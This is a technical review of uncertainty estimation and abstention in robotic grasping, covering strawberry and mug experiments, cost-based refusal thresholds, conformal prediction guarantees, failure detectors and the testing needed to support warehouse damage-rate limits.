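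Part of the improvement may come from choosing grasps within the arm's reach rather than from accounting for uncertainty. Re-ranking favours the side of the object that faces the camera, which in this set-up is also the side nearest the robot, and the researchers observed fewer grasps that the arm could not reach. A rule that preferred the near side might have achieved some of the same gain, but they did not test one. The whole process took about six seconds.

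### Avoiding the place where a handle might be

Both methods so far depend on dropout, which measures disagreement between versions of a network. In the handle example, every version could give the points behind the mug the same probability of 0.17. The spread would then be zero even though nobody could tell from the image where the handle is.

*Shape Completion with Prediction of Uncertain Regions* (Humt, Winkelbauer and Hillenbrand, 2023) studied this kind of ambiguity, which comes from the viewpoint and not from the network. To create training labels, software rotated each mug to find other orientations that gave nearly the same image, and labelled every place the handle could be in those orientations as "uncertain". The network learned to classify points in space as free, occupied or uncertain.

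They also tried a method that needs no such labels. At a real surface, the predicted probability rises from near 0 to near 1 within a short distance. In the arc that may contain a handle, it stays low and changes slowly. Software can therefore mark points where the probability is low but not negligible and changes little from one point to the next.

To measure the benefit, the researchers generated 1,024 grasps per mug for a large four-fingered hand and discarded those that passed through the uncertain region. Quality in the table is a variant of the epsilon metric, computed on the mug's true shape. Overlap is the volume shared by the predicted and true uncertain regions, divided by the volume they cover together. None of the four networks was trained on these mugs. The last row uses a network that generates varied shapes from random inputs.

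| How the region was found | Overlap with true region | Quality, region ignored | Quality, region avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labelled regions | 19.4% | 1.86 | 2.30 |
| Slow change in probability | 6.6% | 1.97 | 2.35 |
| Dropout spread | 4.9% | 1.62 | 2.07 |
| Spread of generated shapes | 5.5% | 1.71 | 1.94 |

Dropout located the region badly, as expected if it measures a different kind of uncertainty. Yet avoiding its region improved the grasps about as much as avoiding the more accurate ones. Humt and colleagues attribute this to the size of the hand. Its fingers are so large compared with a mug that they run into even a poorly placed region, so the software discards the grasp anyway. Accuracy would probably matter more with a slim two-finger gripper. Because they were inaccurate, the regions from dropout and from generated shapes also sometimes blocked every grasp.

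The benefit nearly disappeared on real depth images. With the network trained on labelled regions, average quality rose only from 0.93 to 0.98 when the planner avoided the region. The depth images often lacked the handle even when it was in plain view, so the network marked a region behind the mug, as if the handle were hidden there. A gripper that relied on this region would avoid empty space at the back and could hit the handle at the front. The test also used only computed grasps on one type of object, with no physical lifts.

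### From ranking grasps to refusing a berry

All of these methods still choose a grasp whenever one is available. UNCLE-Grasp, the system by Mansour and colleagues for strawberries behind leaves, can also leave the object alone. It works in nine steps:

1. Find a berry in the image and extract its visible points.
2. Run the completion network 20 times with dropout to get 20 versions of the berry.
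3. Measure how much each point moves between versions. If the average over the whole berry exceeds a limit, abstain.
4. Use an existing detector, Contact-GraspNet, to propose 200 grasps on each version.
5. Discard grasps whose fingers would close on points with a high average spread.
6. Discard grasps that approach more than about 45 degrees away from the frontal direction, or whose fingers would close along a line within 60 degrees of vertical.
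7. Discard grasps that bring a jaw within 5 millimetres of any point on the completed berry.
8. Compute one epsilon value for each version from the grasps that remain, or use zero if none remain.
9. Attempt the berry only if the epsilon values are high enough compared with how much they vary.

The spread of point n in step 3 is

$$u_n=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\|p_n^{(k)}-\bar p_n\bigr\|^2}$$

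where K is the number of versions, p_n^(k) is the point's position in version k and p̄_n is its average position. The last step uses a lower confidence bound, the mean of the epsilon values minus z standard deviations:

$$\text{LCB}=\bar\varepsilon-z\,\sigma_\varepsilon$$

The robot attempts the grasp if the result is above zero. Comparing two berries with the same mean shows the effect of the second term. The example uses five versions of each berry and a z of 1.64, which would give a one-sided 95% bound if the values were normally distributed.

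| Epsilon values | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.038 | Attempt |
| 0.12, 0, 0.11, 0, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.060 | −0.048 | Abstain |

The two berries would score the same on an average alone, as in the method of Lundell and colleagues. Their bounds differ because two versions of the second berry have no usable grasp.

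UNCLE-Grasp itself uses smaller values of z, from 0.75 for a fully visible berry to 1.28 for the most hidden ones. With a z of 0.75, the second berry's bound is 0.005, so the robot would attempt to grasp it. If some of the 20 versions have an epsilon of zero and the rest all have the same positive value, the robot attempts the grasp with up to seven zeros when z is 1.28 and up to 12 when z is 0.75. Mansour and colleagues state that z is a tuning value, not a calibrated confidence level.

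The bound also doesn't require a minimum grip strength. A berry passes even if all its versions have an epsilon of 0.001, because the values don't vary, but the slightest disturbance could break such a grip. The value of z depends on how much of the berry the leaves hide. In the experiments, this amount came from the artificial leaf's size setting, but a robot in a greenhouse would have to estimate it.

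### What the pooled epsilon value measures

Step 8 has a more basic problem. The epsilon value combines the contacts of all the grasps that remain on a version, as if many fingers held the berry at once, but the robot makes only one grasp with two fingers.

The calculation treats each fingertip as a hard point contact. Two hard contacts never give force closure, because the berry can still spin about the line that joins them. The epsilon value of any single two-finger grasp is therefore zero, and the pooled value can be positive only if grasps along different lines remain.

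This can make the worse version score higher. A version with one excellent grasp through the middle of the berry gets a zero, while a version with two mediocre grasps at right angles can get a positive value, because the contacts of one grasp resist the spin that the other allows. A positive bound does not imply that at least one feasible grasp exists, although Mansour and colleagues take it as a sign that one does.

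The pooled value may still be useful as a measure of variety. A berry that the gripper can hold from several directions in all 20 versions is probably an easy target. Counting the remaining grasps might work just as well, but the experiments did not compare the two. They also never tested the lower bound separately from the spread filters, so they do not show how much the bound contributes.

A sounder version would evaluate the same grasp on all 20 shapes, as Lundell and colleagues do, use a soft contact model, and apply the lower bound to that grasp's epsilon values. However, it would still treat the berry as rigid. *A Novel Simulation-Based Quality Metric for Evaluating Grasps on 3D Deformable Objects* (2022) points out that the contact points on a soft object keep changing as it deforms, which violates an assumption of the epsilon metric.

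### Results on strawberries

Mansour and colleagues ran ten simulated trials with five berries each at every level of occlusion, and five trials with four berries each on a real arm. They compared UNCLE-Grasp with two simpler systems that complete each berry once. One also applies the geometric filters in steps 6 and 7, and the other carries out the detector's highest-scoring grasp without them. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across trials, and the numbers of attempts were derived from the reported rates.

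| Test | System | Attempts | Success over attempts | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, about 87% hidden, 50 berries | UNCLE-Grasp | 43 | 0.870 ± 0.140 | 0.740 ± 0.092 |
| | Geometric filters only | 44 | 0.780 ± 0.129 | 0.680 ± 0.098 |
| Real arm, about 87% hidden, 20 berries | UNCLE-Grasp | 5 | 0.800 ± 0.400 | 0.200 ± 0.100 |
| | Geometric filters only | 17 | 0.483 ± 0.170 | 0.400 ± 0.122 |
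| | No filters | 19 | 0.600 ± 0.255 | 0.550 ± 0.187 |
| Simulation, nothing hidden, 50 berries | UNCLE-Grasp | 26 | 0.742 ± 0.280 | 0.360 ± 0.150 |
| | Geometric filters only | 45 | 0.675 ± 0.216 | 0.600 ± 0.179 |

When berries were 87% hidden in simulation, UNCLE-Grasp picked 37 instead of 34 and failed six times instead of ten. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

On the real arm, it failed only once, compared with nine failures for the system with geometric filters and eight for the one without filters. But it picked only four berries, while the other two picked eight and 11, respectively. Mansour and colleagues highlight the comparison between its 0.800 and the geometric system's 0.483, although the unfiltered system scored 0.600. The 0.800 comes from four successes in five attempts. A robot that succeeds 58% of the time, as the unfiltered one did over its 19 attempts,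 would succeed at least four times in about 30% of five-attempt runs.

When no part of the berry was hidden, caution brought almost no benefit. UNCLE-Grasp picked 18 berries in 26 attempts (69%), and the simpler system picked 30 in 45 (67%). The table shows a larger gap because the reported figures average the success rates of the ten trials, so a trial with one attempt counts as much as a trial with five. By skipping 19 more berries, UNCLE-Grasp avoided seven failures but gave up 12 successes.

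The same averaging method affects the most realistic test, in which real leaves covered about 70% of each berry. The reported success over attempts is 0.517 for UNCLE-Grasp and 0.367 for the system with geometric filters. However, the reported rates imply that each system picked four of 20 berries, UNCLE-Grasp in 12 attempts and the other in nine. Over all attempts, the more cautious UNCLE-Grasp did worse (33% against 44%), though neither figure is reliable with so few grasps.

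In the other tests on the real arm, software deleted points from the camera data to imitate leaves, so nothing blocked the gripper. The berries were plastic, so a grip that would have bruised a real strawberry could count as a success. That is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent damage. Each decision took 57.5 seconds, compared with 11.9 seconds with only geometric filters and 2.5 seconds with none.

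Some of the failures involved neighbouring berries, which UNCLE-Grasp does not take into account. In a separate test with simple grasps aimed at the centre of each berry, treating the neighbours as obstacles lowered the rate of hitting them from 43% to 14%. That version also planned grasps using completed shapes instead of partial ones, so either or both changes could have caused the improvement.

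Another weakness is that UNCLE-Grasp attempted grasps most often when the most of the berry was hidden. In simulation, it attempted 52% of fully visible berries, about 30% of those with a small or moderate part hidden, 60% of those with 63% hidden and 86% of those with 87% hidden. Mansour and colleagues suggest that with so few visible points, the network falls back on a standard strawberry shape. The points still vary more between runs, but the shapes all allow similar grasps, so the lower bound stays above zero.

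For strawberries, the standard shape is often close enough because the berries are so similar. The paper acknowledges, however, that dropout runs can agree on a shape even when the image doesn't show enough to determine it. If the same system were used on a mug with its handle hidden, all 20 versions of the shape might lack the handle and lead to the same seemingly good grasps, and the robot would close its gripper on the handle without any warning.

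## When should the robot refuse a grasp, and what should it do instead?

UNCLE-Grasp attempts to grasp a strawberry whenever the lower confidence bound is above zero, and it would apply the same rule to a mug beside a glass bottle. To protect property, a rule for refusing grasps also has to account for how much damage a failed grasp would cause.

### A threshold based on cost

Let V be the value of a successful grasp, D the damage from a failed one, and c the cost of deferring, for example by leaving the mug for a person to pick up. If the grasp succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth pV − (1 − p)D on average, while deferring is worth −c. The robot should attempt the grasp only if

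$$p>\frac{D-c}{V+D}$$

Suppose V is 1 and c is 0.2. If a failure only drops a carton back into the bin and D is 1, the threshold is 0.4, so the robot should attempt some grasps that are more likely to fail than succeed. If a failure breaks the bottle and D is 50, the threshold is about 0.976. If deferring stops a packing line and c is 5, the threshold for the same bottle falls to 0.88.

Bad calibration does more harm when the threshold is higher. With D at 50, a grasp rated 0.98 just passes. If the rating is right, attempting the grasp loses 0.02 on average, compared with 0.2 for deferring. If such grasps succeed only 90% of the time, the average loss is 4.1, about twenty times the loss from deferring. With D at 1, the same error would not change the decision, because both 0.98 and 0.90 are far above the threshold of 0.4.

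A single success probability is not enough if failures differ in cost. When failure of type i has probability p_i and causes damage D_i, the robot should attempt the grasp only if

$$V\Bigl(1-\sum_i p_i\Bigr)-\sum_i p_iD_i>-c$$

Suppose dropping the mug costs 2 and hitting the bottle costs 50. The following three grasps all succeed 95% of the time:

| Chance of dropping the mug | Chance of hitting the bottle | Average result | Decision |
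|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.85 | Attempt |
| 4% | 1% | 0.37 | Attempt |
| 0% | 5% | −1.55 | Defer |

A perfectly calibrated success score would be 0.95 for all three. The system by Lou and colleagues estimates the risks of an unstable grip and a collision separately, but multiplies the probabilities into one score that doesn't distinguish between the two risks.

### Success against attempt rate

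Ranking targets by the score of the chosen grasp can show how much a robot gains by refusing the least promising ones, even if the scores are not calibrated probabilities. An evaluator removes targets one by one, starting with the lowest score, and plots the success rate of the attempted grasps against the share of targets attempted. The curve rises as that share falls if the score is informative, and stays flat otherwise.

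Sarowar and Kim measured such curves in simulated tests. The table shows two points on each curve. The ensemble consists of five networks that evaluate grasps from the image without a model of the object.

| Method | All scenes attempted | Most confident quarter attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 70.5% | 93.8% |
| Planner that trusts one pose | 79.1% | 90.2% |
| Planner with a pose posterior | 85.9% | 98.8% |
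| One pose, partly hidden objects | 68.3% | 86.1% |
| Pose posterior, partly hidden objects | 75.0% | 95.9% |

The first two curves cross, so the ensemble is the worse choice if the robot has to attempt every target but the better one if it can leave three quarters of them. A comparison at a single attempt rate would not show this. With D at 50, only the 98.8% in the third row exceeds the 97.6% threshold. On partly hidden objects, even the most confident quarter of the posterior planner's grasps would lose more on average than deferring.

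### Prediction sets for a grasp

Split conformal prediction is a way to choose the cut-off from data. It gives each grasp a set of possible outcomes, which can contain "held", "dropped", both or neither. The procedure has five steps:

1. In each of n calibration scenes, let the planner choose a grasp, and record its success score p̂ and whether it held.
2. Compute the error of each score, which is 1 − p̂ if the grasp held and p̂ if it failed.
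3. Choose an acceptable error level α, sort the errors, and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom as the cut-off q.
4. For a new grasp, put "held" in the set if 1 − p̂ is at most q, and "dropped" if p̂ is at most q.
5. Attempt the grasp only if the set contains "held" and nothing else.

With a cut-off of 0.3, the prediction set for a grasp scored 0.85 contains only "held", the set for a score of 0.2 contains only "dropped", and the set for a score of 0.5 is empty. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 puts both outcomes in the set for 0.5. The robot attempts only the grasp scored 0.85, because no other set contains "held" alone.

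Sarowar and Kim used 2,600 calibration scenes and an error level of 0.1, so their cut-off was the 2,341st smallest error. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why this works. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 2,601 ranks. The new error is therefore at or below the cut-off 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

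The planner with the pose posterior got a set containing only "held" in 84.9% of the 2,579 test scenes, and 97.2% of those grasps succeeded, with about 61 failures in 2,190 attempts. The planner that uses a single pose got such a set in 84.4% of scenes, and 90.4% of those grasps succeeded, with about 209 failures in 2,177 attempts. Only about 22% of the grasps the posterior planner refused would have succeeded, so it lost few successful grasps by refusing.

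At an error level of 0.05, the planner that relies on one pose never got a prediction set containing only "held". This happens if more than 5% of the calibration grasps failed despite a perfect score. The cut-off is then 1, and since no score or error can exceed 1, every set contains both "held" and "dropped".

But a 97.2% success rate is too low for the glass bottle. With D at 50, each attempt would lose 0.43 on average, about twice the loss from deferring. Grasps succeeded 98.8% of the time in the quarter of scenes where confidence was highest, so they must have succeeded only about 96.5% of the time in the other scenes attempted. The average over all attempts can hide this difference, so the threshold has to apply to the least promising grasp the robot still attempts.

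### What the guarantee covers

The 90% guarantee applies to all prediction sets together, including those for grasps that the robot refuses. In 1,000 scenes, it allows about 100 sets to miss the true outcome. If the robot attempts only 200 of these grasps and all 100 misses are among them, half of its attempts fail even though the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee implies a weak limit for the attempted grasps, because their failure rate cannot exceed the error level divided by the attempt rate. For the posterior planner, this limit is 0.1/0.849, or nearly 12%. The failure rate observed in testing was much lower, at 2.8%, but it is not guaranteed. Guaranteeing a failure rate below 2.4% at the same attempt rate would require an error level of about 0.02, and a stricter level usually makes the robot refuse more grasps.

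Even the 90% depends on exchangeability, which Sarowar and Kim did not establish. Their calibration images, like their test images, are not fully independent. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists this kind of dependence as one of three common problems with robot data, along with changing conditions and missing labels. Refusing grasps adds to the missing labels, because nobody learns whether a refused grasp would have held.

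A better target would be the error rate among the grasps the robot attempts. For prediction in general, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes rules for when to abstain so that the error rate among the remaining answers stays below a limit.

### Limiting the failures that slip through

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how to limit the share of failures that happen without a warning. Calibration requires only failed grasps. In the simplest version, one collects 19 failures and lets the robot attempt a new grasp only if it scores higher than all 19. A new failure is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of scoring highest and being attempted. The researchers' version needs a few more examples, and they found that about 30 were enough in practice.

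A test of the warning system used success scores from a Dex-Net network on recorded grasps of synthetic objects and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. With the limit on missed failures set at 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false warnings for 11% of good grasps. With the limit at 10%, it missed 10% and gave false warnings for 4%. The guarantee on missed failures does not depend on the quality of the scores. It still held when random numbers replaced them, but between 90% and 95% of good grasps then triggered a warning.

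The failure rate among attempted grasps also depends on how hard the targets are. If 800 of 1,000 proposed grasps would hold, the system with the 5% limit accepts 722, of which ten fail (1.4%). If only 500 would hold, it accepts 470, of which 25 fail (5.3%). In both cases the system accepts 5% of the grasps that would fail, as long as the failures are of the same kind as those used for calibration.

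The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If many warehouses each calibrated on 19 of their own failures, about 38% would have a true miss rate above 5%. Luo and colleagues add that missed failures may cluster, so the guarantee is more reassuring for a single user than for a company with a large fleet. It is also less reassuring for a warehouse with a thousand identical mugs, where missed failures could cluster in the same way.

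A robot can also refuse a grasp because it may have identified the wrong object. The system in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) considers a grasp only if its conformal set contains exactly one explanation of the scene, and that explanation names an object that fits the instruction. The system then separately checks reach, collisions and gripper opening. A rival explanation with a probability of just 7% is enough to block the grasp under the cut-off of 0.937, which was set from 20 calibration episodes. The paper presents this cut-off as a practical rule without a coverage guarantee because the researchers had looked at those episodes during development.

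### Another grasp or another view

The drawbacks of refusing a grasp depend on what the robot does next. The easiest response is to try another grasp, but if the robot has already picked the candidate with the highest score, every other candidate scores lower. It needs new candidates, or a ranking by expected cost, which can put a weaker grip first if it is farther from a bottle the robot could hit. Generating candidates until one scores high enough is also risky, because it favours grasps that the model overrates.

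Another camera view is more valuable when a failed grasp would do more damage. Suppose a successful grasp gains 1, a failed one loses D, and deferring loses 0.2. The grasp has a 90% chance of holding, and a second view would show whether it will. With the view, the robot would attempt the grasp nine times out of ten and defer otherwise, for an average gain of 0.88. Without it, if D is 50, the robot would defer and lose 0.2, so the view is worth up to 1.08. If D is 1, the robot would attempt the grasp and gain 0.8 on average, so the view is worth at most 0.08.

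Arruda (2019), in *Generative and predictive models for robust manipulation*, tested planned views on a real arm with a five-fingered hand. The robot first chose views of the places where its fingers would touch the object. It then looked at the space that the hand would pass through, which the software divided into voxels 2.5 millimetres wide, and estimated the chance of a collision as

$$P(\text{collision})=1-\prod_{s}(1-p_s)$$

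where p_s is the probability that voxel s contains something. If the result was too high, the robot rejected the reach and planned a new one.

In tests on 14 new objects with four trials each, the robot succeeded in 45 of 56 trials (80.4%) with planned views and 36 of 56 (64.3%) with the same number of randomly chosen views. Chance could just about explain this difference. With random views, the robot carried out even reaches with an estimated collision probability of 1, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of better views from that of rejecting risky reaches.

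Many of those supposedly certain collisions did not prevent a successful grasp, and Arruda considers the estimate oversensitive. The formula treats voxels as independent, so the estimate rises quickly with distance. If the hand has to pass through ten unseen voxels (2.5 centimetres), each with an even chance of being occupied, the estimated chance of a collision is 99.9%. Avoiding collisions could also weaken the grip. On a tube of toothpaste, the reach with the fewest collisions sometimes led to a very poor hold.

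Where the object's model is known, a second view may add little, as it did for Sarowar and Kim.

### Testing the object first

Another view of an object would not reduce uncertainty about its weight or friction. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that simulates a planned motion before the robot carries it out. In the paper's simulated example, one arm picks up a box and hands it to another. The filter first simulates the whole motion with the most likely mass and friction, then simulates only the moments closest to failure again, for 48 × 48 combinations of mass and friction.

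Each combination gets a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the box is about to slip or a motor has reached its limit. The filter averages these numbers, weighted by how likely each combination is, and rejects the motion if the average is 0.75 or more at any of the chosen moments. Slip risk scored 0.733 and motor load scored 0.781, so the filter rejected the handover.

The robot could then make a small test movement to learn more about the box. The researchers imitated the result of such a test by narrowing the range of possible values, and the scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367. But they also assumed a box that was a fifth lighter and raised its friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.8, so the improvement did not come only from reduced uncertainty.

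The average can hide bad cases, as the averaged epsilon metric does in the Dex-Net labels. If the number is 0.6 in 70% of cases and 1, the point of slipping, in the other 30%, the average is 0.72 and the filter accepts the motion despite that 30% chance. Johansson and colleagues had no fallback motion for rejected plans and state that the method doesn't absolutely guarantee safety.

### Moving neighbours, slowing down or calling a person

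If the bottle is in the way, the robot could move it first, but it would have to touch the object it is trying to protect. Pushing objects aside helped the *MS-MEM* system on a real shelf, but the plank that moved stored items in *Stow* sometimes caused damage. Arruda suggests a way to make pushing safer. Networks predict where a pushed object will end up and how uncertain that prediction is, and the planner penalises pushes with uncertain outcomes. Arruda's robot pushed a box towards a target position, so using the method to clear fragile neighbours would need a separate test.

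Slowing down can reduce the damage from a bad grasp because a slower arm stops sooner after contact, though it does not improve the grasp pose. If a slow approach with a force limit reduced D from 50 to 5, the threshold would fall from 0.976 to 0.8, and the robot could attempt many grasps that it would otherwise refuse. A slow approach would not help if a mug slipped out later and fell from a height.

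A human operator can handle many targets that the robot can't, but frequent calls for help take up the operator's time. A robot that handles 225 items an hour, about the rate in *Stow*, and refuses 15% of them would call for help about 34 times an hour. At one minute per call, the calls would take more than half of one person's working time. An operator who sees only the robot's camera image may also miss details that the camera did not capture. The warning system by Luo and colleagues could alert an operator, but their grasping test used recorded data, so it does not show whether a person would have done better.

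### Feeling a slip before it happens

Once the fingers touch the object, the robot can measure things that no camera image contains. Boonstra, Willemet and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to estimate incipient slip with tactile sensing to gently grasp objects*, built soft fingertips with a camera inside that watches 82 coloured markers move as the skin deforms. From these images, a network estimates the safety margin

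$$\Gamma=\frac{f^*-f}{f^*}$$

where f is the friction force at the contact and f* is the force at which the object would start to slide. At a margin of 40%, the contact carries 60% of what it can hold. If the margin falls below its target, the gripper squeezes harder.

The network produces 50 estimates a second, and the gripper reacts to a sudden change in load within about 100 milliseconds. A falling object drops 5 centimetres in that time, so a warning before the slip is much more useful than one after it. In tests on a strawberry, a mandarin and a banana, the gripper used 1 to 3 newtons of force. Slips became rarer as the target margin rose from 20% to 60%, and at 60% the strawberry never slipped completely, though each setting had only five trials.

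The reported accuracy of 98.2% is 1 minus the mean squared error, so the typical error is about 13 percentage points, which is large for a target of 40%. On slippery surfaces with no margin left, errors reached 40 points. These may be overestimates, since a margin cannot be far below zero, and overestimates would make the gripper squeeze too little. Boonstra and colleagues instead describe them as underestimates, which would make it squeeze too hard.

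The gripper never pressed with more than 3.2 newtons, to protect its fingertips. Such a limit also protects fragile objects, but at a friction coefficient of 0.3, two fingers could hold only about 200 grams. A fingertip sensor cannot prevent damage that happens before the fingertips touch anything, such as the wrist knocking over the bottle.

### Failure detectors for robots that output motions

Vision-language-action models give no grasp pose to score, and many systems built on them cannot refuse. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) lists four methods that generate several candidate motions and carry out the best one, even if all of them are poor. Researchers have therefore developed detectors that watch the robot while it moves:

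- *SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from the internal activity of the robot's own network.
- *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks whether this activity looks unusual and whether successive planned motions agree. It needs no examples of failure.
- *Foresight* (2026) uses a second network that predicts how the scene will change in response to the robot's actions. Its computing time may rule it out for fast movements.

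*FailureSpot* (2026) follows *SAFE* in setting the alarm threshold from successful runs. The threshold varies during the task because scores change even in normal operation. This calibration limits false alarms, whereas the rule by Luo and colleagues limits missed failures. A detector calibrated this way can keep its false alarms at 5% and still miss most failures. The limit on false alarms holds only if conditions match those during calibration, as *Foresight* acknowledges. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates detectors on deliberately altered scenes to make them more robust.

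Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on such alarms helps. They saved the state of a simulated robot at regular points during a task, then tried different responses many times from each point. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on a set of altered scenes. In 14 of these failures, it still had at least an even chance of success at some point if it simply continued. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also release the object, back off and try again. In the other 32, neither response gave it at least an even chance at any point.

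They also calculated how many false alarms it takes to cancel the time a failure detector saves, if each alarm makes the robot stop and start again. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts fail, a failed attempt wastes half as much time as a reset takes, and a successful attempt takes half as long as a failed one. A detector that stops every failure immediately saves the time of 25 resets. Each false alarm uses up the time of about 1.08 resets, for the reset and the repeated attempt, so the savings are gone after 23 false alarms in 950 good attempts, or 2.4%.

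In the simulations, the false-alarm limit for such a perfect detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%. The real detectors were tuned to a rate of 5%, which exceeds that limit. A detector that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress increased the cost per completed task by 0.08 resets compared with never intervening. Standard measures of detection quality and timing favoured the detectors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons did.

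The result could be very different for fragile goods. Every failure in these simulations was a robot running out of time, so nothing broke and an early stop could save only time. If each correct alarm in the example also prevented damage worth five resets, the robot could raise false alarms on about 27% of its good attempts and still break even. However, the alarm would have to come before the gripper reaches the bottle, and a detector that recognises failure from a lack of progress would probably be too late.

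## What would have to be shown before the signal could be relied on for safety?

A warehouse can use a refusal signal to raise its pick rate or to limit damage. For the pick rate, the signal only has to help on average. To limit damage, the warehouse also needs to know how often the signal misses a grasp that breaks something, and it can learn very little about that from an average improvement.

Baek (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity-based Optimization Methods for Robot Systems*, reports that taking uncertainty into account brought an average improvement of more than 60% across three sets of experiments, one of them on grasp selection by a humanoid robot. The results varied so much that Baek considers the benefit highly dependent on the application. A warehouse could reasonably try such a method to pick more items, but it could not infer an upper limit on breakage from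 the average. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that an uncertainty estimator has to meet the requirements of its application, because each standard technique has its own strengths and weaknesses.

### What gets past the signal

Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 grasps an hour, 2% of them are bad, and the signal catches 80% of the bad ones. Of the 20 bad grasps, the robot refuses 16 and carries out four, or 0.4% of all proposed grasps. How much damage these four cause depends on the goods:

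$$\text{damage rate}=b\,(1-r)\,d$$

Here b is the share of proposed grasps that are bad, r is the share of those that the signal catches, and d is the chance that a bad grasp causes damage if the robot carries it out. The table shows what this means for a warehouse that accepts one damaged item per 10,000 proposed grasps.

| Chance that a bad grasp causes damage | Damage per 10,000 if the signal catches 80% | Share the signal must catch |
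|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 (about the share of falls in *Stow* that led to damage) | 0.7 | 70% |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 95% |
| Every time | 40 | 99.5% |

The same signal is good enough for packaged goods and far too weak for bare glass.

The formula assumes that the missed grasps are no more harmful than the caught ones, which may be wrong. Suppose one of the 20 bad grasps would hit a bottle that is missing from the point cloud. A signal that misses this grasp but catches 16 of the other 19 still has a catch rate of 80%, yet the robot breaks a bottle every hour, or ten per 10,000 grasps. A single catch rate is not enough, and Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, ask for evidence of which types of error a protective measure can mitigate, and what proportion of them.

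### How many grasps it takes to support a damage rate

If the true damage rate is p, the chance of n damage-free grasps in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956 grasps, or about 30 hours of work at 1,000 grasps an hour. If something breaks during the test, the test has to be longer. Before the test starts, the warehouse has to choose how many damaged items it will allow.

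| Damaged items allowed | Grasps needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 77,500 |

Even a robot that averages one damaging grasp in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the shortest test, which requires 30,000 grasps without damage.

These numbers also hold only if inspection catches all the damage. The defect detector that Mitash and colleagues trained found 73% of packaging defects. If inspection is no better than that, 30,000 apparently clean grasps support a limit of only about 1 in 7,300.

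Repeating a grasp on the same product adds less evidence than grasping a new one. If a test grasps each of 1,000 products 30 times, and a given product either always survives or always breaks, the test has only 1,000 independent cases. A test with no damage then supports an upper limit on the damage rate of about 1 in 330. If the gripper, the network or the range of goods changes, earlier results no longer count unless the warehouse can show that the change does not affect damage.

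A test can be much shorter if the dangerous scenes are known. Suppose glass stands beside the target in 1% of picks and other picks cause practically no damage. The overall limit of 1 in 10,000 then allows a damage rate of 1 in 100 in the scenes with glass, and 299 grasps without damage in such scenes are enough to support that rate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on using AI in safety functions, which recommends this kind of emphasis on rare events with serious consequences. The shorter test is sufficient only if glass is present in no more than 1% of picks and the other picks cause practically no damage, and both assumptions need their own evidence.

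If the mix of scenes changes, the damage rate can change even though the robot works exactly as before. The overall rate is

$$\lambda=\sum_s w_s\lambda_s$$

where w_s is the share of picks in scenes of type s and λ_s is the damage rate in those scenes. Suppose the robot damages 50 items per 10,000 picks beside glass and 0.2 elsewhere. If 1% of the test scenes contain glass, the overall rate is 0.7 per 10,000, which meets the limit. If the share of such scenes rises to 5% before Christmas, the rate becomes 2.7. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the failure rate estimated in testing and the rate in operation the "assurance gap".

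They sort the uncertainty behind this gap into four levels, adapted from work by Dow. For a picking robot, the levels correspond roughly to these questions:

1. How much does the outcome vary by chance, even with identical mugs and grasps?
2. How precisely has the test measured the damage rate?
3. Do the tested goods and scenes represent those in use?
4. Does anyone know all the important ways in which the robot can cause damage?

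Running 300,000 grasps instead of 30,000 answers the second question better but may not help answer the last two, which depend partly on judgement. Burton and Herd therefore conclude that a safety argument has to combine statistics with qualitative reasoning.

### When the prediction and the warning fail together

An uncertainty signal usually uses the same camera image as the grasp detector, and often the same training data. A fault in either can cause a bad grasp and also keep the estimated uncertainty low.

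Suppose the warehouse adds a second signal that also catches 80% of bad grasps. If the two signals miss grasps for unrelated reasons, the second catches about 80% of the four bad grasps an hour that pass the first, leaving about 0.8 an hour. If two of those four involve glass that neither signal can detect, at least two an hour still get through.

For this reason, TR 5469 addresses how independent a learned monitor is of the system it monitors. It suggests varying the development team, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. The networks in an ordinary ensemble share all of these, so they are far from independent of one another. An ultrasonic sensor would add more independence, because glass reflects sound but lets light through. It would have different weaknesses, because soft goods absorb sound.

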